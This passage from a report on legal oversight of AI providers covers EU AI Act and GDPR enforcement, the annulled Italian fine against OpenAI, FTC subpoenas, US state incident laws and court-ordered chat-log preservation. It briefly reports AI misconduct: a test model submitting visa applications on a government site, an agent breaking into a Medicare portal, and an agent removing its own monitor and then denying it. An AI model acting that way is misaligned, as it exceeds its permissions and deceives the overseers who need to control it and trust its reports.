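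One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows the EU's harmonised standards, but the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, so a developer still can't look up what an adequate log contains. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

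### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand a model's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a risk on a European scale, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request the source code and access to the model through the API or other technical means. An expert with such access could read token probabilities, which outside testers of production models usually can't see.

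Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses a request for documents up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce these requests, so the lack of a published case is weak evidence that it hasn't made any.

These powers are for enforcing the Act's own duties, which cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, severe risks and cybersecurity. Data protection authorities are mostly responsible for judging whether a provider's employee had a good reason to open a stored conversation.

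Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report can be brief, but the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

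A company that hasn't signed still has the duty in the Act, but has to show in some other way that it complies. Signing doesn't create a presumption of compliance. Only a harmonised standard does that, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and by October the Commission hadn't asked for one on general-purpose models. The reporting threshold is high. If a thief spends three weeks writing phishing emails with a stolen API key, the provider may not have to report it unless someone can connect the emails to serious harm.

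### Data protection authorities

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers personal data in any system, whatever its risk class. Its minimisation principle limits a company to the personal data it needs for its purpose. If the insurer's assistant puts a whole claim file into the prompt to answer a question about the claim's status, the insurer may be breaking this principle even if nothing leaks. The GDPR also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need and to protect the rest with security suited to the risk.

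National authorities enforce these rules, and their powers are the closest in European law to an auditor's. They can carry out data protection audits, enter a company's premises, order it to hand over information, and obtain any personal data they need for their work, including stored conversations.

Under the GDPR, the company responsible for the data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the company must tell them too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high, so an auditor should check which rules applied on the day of the leak.

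The insurer is responsible for its policyholders' data, and a provider that processes the data for the insurer must tell it about a leak "without undue delay". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers a company aware of a leak once its provider has told it. If a provider waited 29 days to report a leak, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach, the insurer's 72 hours would start on day 29. The insurer can avoid this by including a deadline in hours in its contract with the provider.

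The GDPR also matters for memorised training text. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion after getting Meta to pause its plans to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

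A company that claims its model is anonymous has to document the evidence. The Board mentions tests of the model's resistance to attacks, including membership inference and the reproduction of training text. If an authority finds the documents unconvincing, it can conclude that the company has failed to show compliance, even without extracting any data itself.

The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". Repeated tries can extract text that a single try misses, so a provider that claims anonymity should report the chance of extraction per try and how many tries it considers reasonably likely.

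### The Italian fine that a court annulled

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went furthest against OpenAI. It opened its case after press reports about a ChatGPT bug of 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and on 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered changes.

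Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training on personal data, and had an inadequate privacy notice and no age checks.

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company whose data processing affects several EU countries normally deals with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of its charges and almost nine months before the fine.

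The Garante had sent Ireland the files on ongoing violations and kept those on violations it considered complete. The court rejected this division and held that a pending case moves to the lead authority at any point before the final decision, whether or not the violation is over. Otherwise, a judge would have to examine the substance of each violation to find out who could rule on it.

The court annulled the decision on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and didn't consider the rest. It therefore never assessed whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante of the breach, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out. The Garante's findings no longer have legal force, but the annulment doesn't clear OpenAI. Just after the ruling, the Garante said it couldn't yet assess whether to appeal because it hadn't seen the court's reasons.

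According to Cross-Border Data Forum, this had been Europe's only final GDPR decision about the months when ChatGPT launched. Authorities got more from companies through faster measures, such as bans and court action. Within weeks of the 2023 ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training and introduced age verification. In 2024, Ireland's data protection authority took X to the Irish High Court over the training of its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train it.

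The Garante can still fine companies that have no establishment in the EU. In July 2026 it fined the US operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, as Radiocor's *AI* reported. The Garante's findings included a deficient privacy notice, weak protection of minors and a late assessment of the risks to personal data. The operator had also been late to appoint the EU representative that the GDPR requires of companies based elsewhere.

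### The Federal Trade Commission and the White House

The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include false promises about privacy or safeguards. In 2023, it sent OpenAI a demand for documents that covered the same March bug, among other subjects.

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, as part of an investigation that began that summer. The subpoenas ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety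 incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

With both a company's promises to customers and its internal records, the FTC can compare what the company said with what it knew. A customer who has only the promises can't do this. For example, if Anthropic promised in June that reviewers' tools block downloads, an internal ticket from the same month about a reviewer downloading a conversation would be good evidence that the promise was false.

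On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't name them. Testimony can supply information missing from documents, such as why OpenAI waited 29 days to report the Medicare breach.

A company can challenge an FTC subpoena, and the agency needs a court order to enforce one. The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, so the subpoenas give customers no new evidence for now. Customers might get some if the case ends in a settlement, because the FTC's privacy settlements have often required a company to have an outside assessor check its controls every two years for 20 years.

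States can use their own consumer protection laws. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If a lawsuit reaches discovery, the states can demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

On 9 October, the leaders of the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, also told companies that they must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. They were responding to Anthropic's disclosure that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the leaders wrote, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement doesn't specify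 a penalty or a means of enforcement.

The task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) states that the meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules, and that the system companies are supposed to use for reporting had not yet been built. An auditor can ask whether a provider reported an incident to the task force, but so far has few criteria for judging whether the report was adequate.

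### State reporting laws and the Medicare breach

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

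The law defines these incidents narrowly, in four categories. The first two are loss of control over a model and theft of its files, but only if death or bodily injury results. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category might include the OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor in October and then denied doing so. A leak of 100,000 chat logs would not fall into any of the four, although California has a separate law on data breaches.

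New York's RAISE Act covers a similar range of severe incidents but gives companies only 72 hours to report them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 no company has had to file a report under it.

The dates of the Medicare breach show how much the deadlines differ. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September. The European rules wouldn't govern a break-in at an Australian portal, but suppose a company had discovered a similar incident within each law's reach on 12 August:

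| Rule | First report due | Would a similar break-in count? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 15 August | Only if it exposed personal data |
| EU Code of Practice | 17 August | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | 27 August | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | 15 August, once the law is in force | Probably not, for the same reason |

Australia also has a breach notification law, but it puts the duty on the organisation that holds the personal information, not on the company whose agent broke in. That organisation has up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, though it can't start assessing one it doesn't know about. If serious harm is likely, it must notify the privacy commissioner and the people affected as soon as practicable.

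The Australian government's response was therefore largely political at first, with public criticism from the prime minister. The documents released to parliament show what OpenAI told the agencies and what officials did next. An investigator with the agent's full transcript and the portal's server logs would have much more information.

### Chat logs in the New York Times case

US courts have gone further than any of these regulators in reaching users' conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles in ordinary use and feared that users who had read articles this way would delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

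The order covered ChatGPT's consumer plans and ordinary API traffic. It didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored no logs for them. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside for the case.

During those months, a user could delete a chat, see it disappear from the history and reasonably believe it would be gone within 30 days, while OpenAI kept a copy. OpenAI's rules allowed this because they make an exception for legal duties. An auditor who tests deletions from summer 2025 should expect most conversations to fail the 30-day test, and then has to check that the order covers each late deletion.

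The publishers also asked for 120 million conversations from before the order. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld that ruling on 5 January 2026.

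If OpenAI's estimate is right, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations, or one in 10,000, are relevant to the case. The others are still useful, because the publishers can't calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles without knowing how many conversations contain none. They also can't check OpenAI's search if they see only its results. The sample could therefore show how often training text comes out when nobody is trying to extract it, which extraction tests don't measure.

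The publishers' lawyers and experts can read chats from people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The judges relied on three protections for those people's privacy: the sample is a small part of tens of billions of conversations, OpenAI removes identifying details, and a court order restricts who may see the material. The restriction on access is important because removing names can leave other personal details in the text.

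A court can obtain this evidence only because it is relevant to the claims in a lawsuit. The court can't order a general audit of OpenAI unrelated to those claims, and if the parties settle, the public may never learn what the sample contained.

### Powers used and powers on paper

| Power | Legal status on 5 December 2026 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act logging duties | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 | None possible yet |
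| Commission's document requests and model evaluations | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Not established |
| Incident reports under the AI Act and its Code | In force | Not established |
| GDPR orders and fines | In force | Temporary ban on ChatGPT in Italy; €15 million fine annulled; Character.AI fined |
| FTC subpoenas and demands for testimony | In force | Used in October 2026; outcome open |
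| White House reporting mandate | Announced without stated penalties | Reporting system announced in October |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not established; reports are exempt from public records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | None possible yet |
| US court orders in civil cases | In force | OpenAI had to preserve chats for over four months, then produce 20 million |

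"Not established" could mean a lot of activity or none. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries, which should at least show whether companies are reporting anything.

### Keeping and deleting the same log

An investigator wants a company to keep its logs, but data protection law requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs. Both demands apply to the conversation of 12 October, in which the insurer's assistant gave policyholder 5512 the address of policyholder 8830. Suppose the insurer is in the EU and deletes conversation text after 90 days and the identifying fields after thirteen months. The text is then due for deletion on 10 January 2027.

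The complaint arrives on Friday 20 November, and the insurer confirms the leak that afternoon. The GDPR gives it 72 hours to notify the authority, including the weekend, so the notification is due by Monday afternoon. The insurer must also keep a record of what happened, the effects and the remedy, so that the authority can check the notification later. On 1 December, policyholder 8830 learns of the leak and demands that the insurer delete every copy of the conversation containing her address.

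The insurer can refuse in part. The right to deletion doesn't apply as far as a company needs the data to meet a legal duty under EU or national law, or to bring or defend a legal claim. "As far as" is the important part, because the insurer has to decide what it needs piece by piece:

| Part of the record | What the insurer does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time, recipient, file number and tool call | Keeps them in the breach record | They show what happened and who received the data |
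| The answer containing the address | Moves one copy to a locked case file | If 8830 claims damages, it proves exactly what the assistant disclosed |
| 5512's remarks about her husband's illness | Deletes them by 10 January | They have no bearing on the leak |
| The 14 other conversations with the same fault | Treats them in the same way | Each has its own victim |
| The rest of the 1,900 conversations | Deletes the text on schedule | The investigation no longer needs it |

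The locked copy needs an end date, such as the date the claim is settled or the time limit for bringing one expires. The insurer should also explain to 8830 why it is keeping the copy. She may want it kept, since deleting it would destroy her best evidence.

If the log uses a hash chain, nobody can recompute the chain once the text of an entry is deleted. The insurer can avoid this by storing each text t separately, picking a long random number r for it, and putting only the hash c = H(r, t) in the log entry. To delete the text, the insurer deletes both t and r. The chain still verifies, because it was computed from c. Without r, nobody can recover a short text such as an address by testing guesses against c.

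The AI Act would add little to this conflict even if the assistant were high-risk. Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, and a log can often meet Article 12 without including the full text of every conversation.

A blanket order from a US court to preserve chats is harder to reconcile with European law. Under the GDPR, a legal duty justifies keeping data only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so a US order isn't enough by itself. European courts enforce a foreign order to hand over data only if an international agreement supports it. A provider that keeps a European user's deleted chats for a US case therefore needs another justification, such as its own interest in defending the case. It has to show that this interest outweighs the user's, which is difficult for millions of chats unrelated to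 the dispute. If it deletes the chats instead, the US court may punish it for destroying evidence.

A narrower order can reduce the conflict, but how narrow it can be depends on what the records are for. A random sample drawn before deletion is enough to estimate how often a model reproduces news articles, so the provider can delete the rest. The insurer needs records of all 1,900 conversations to find everyone whose address the assistant gave away, but it can keep only the identifying fields and delete the text.
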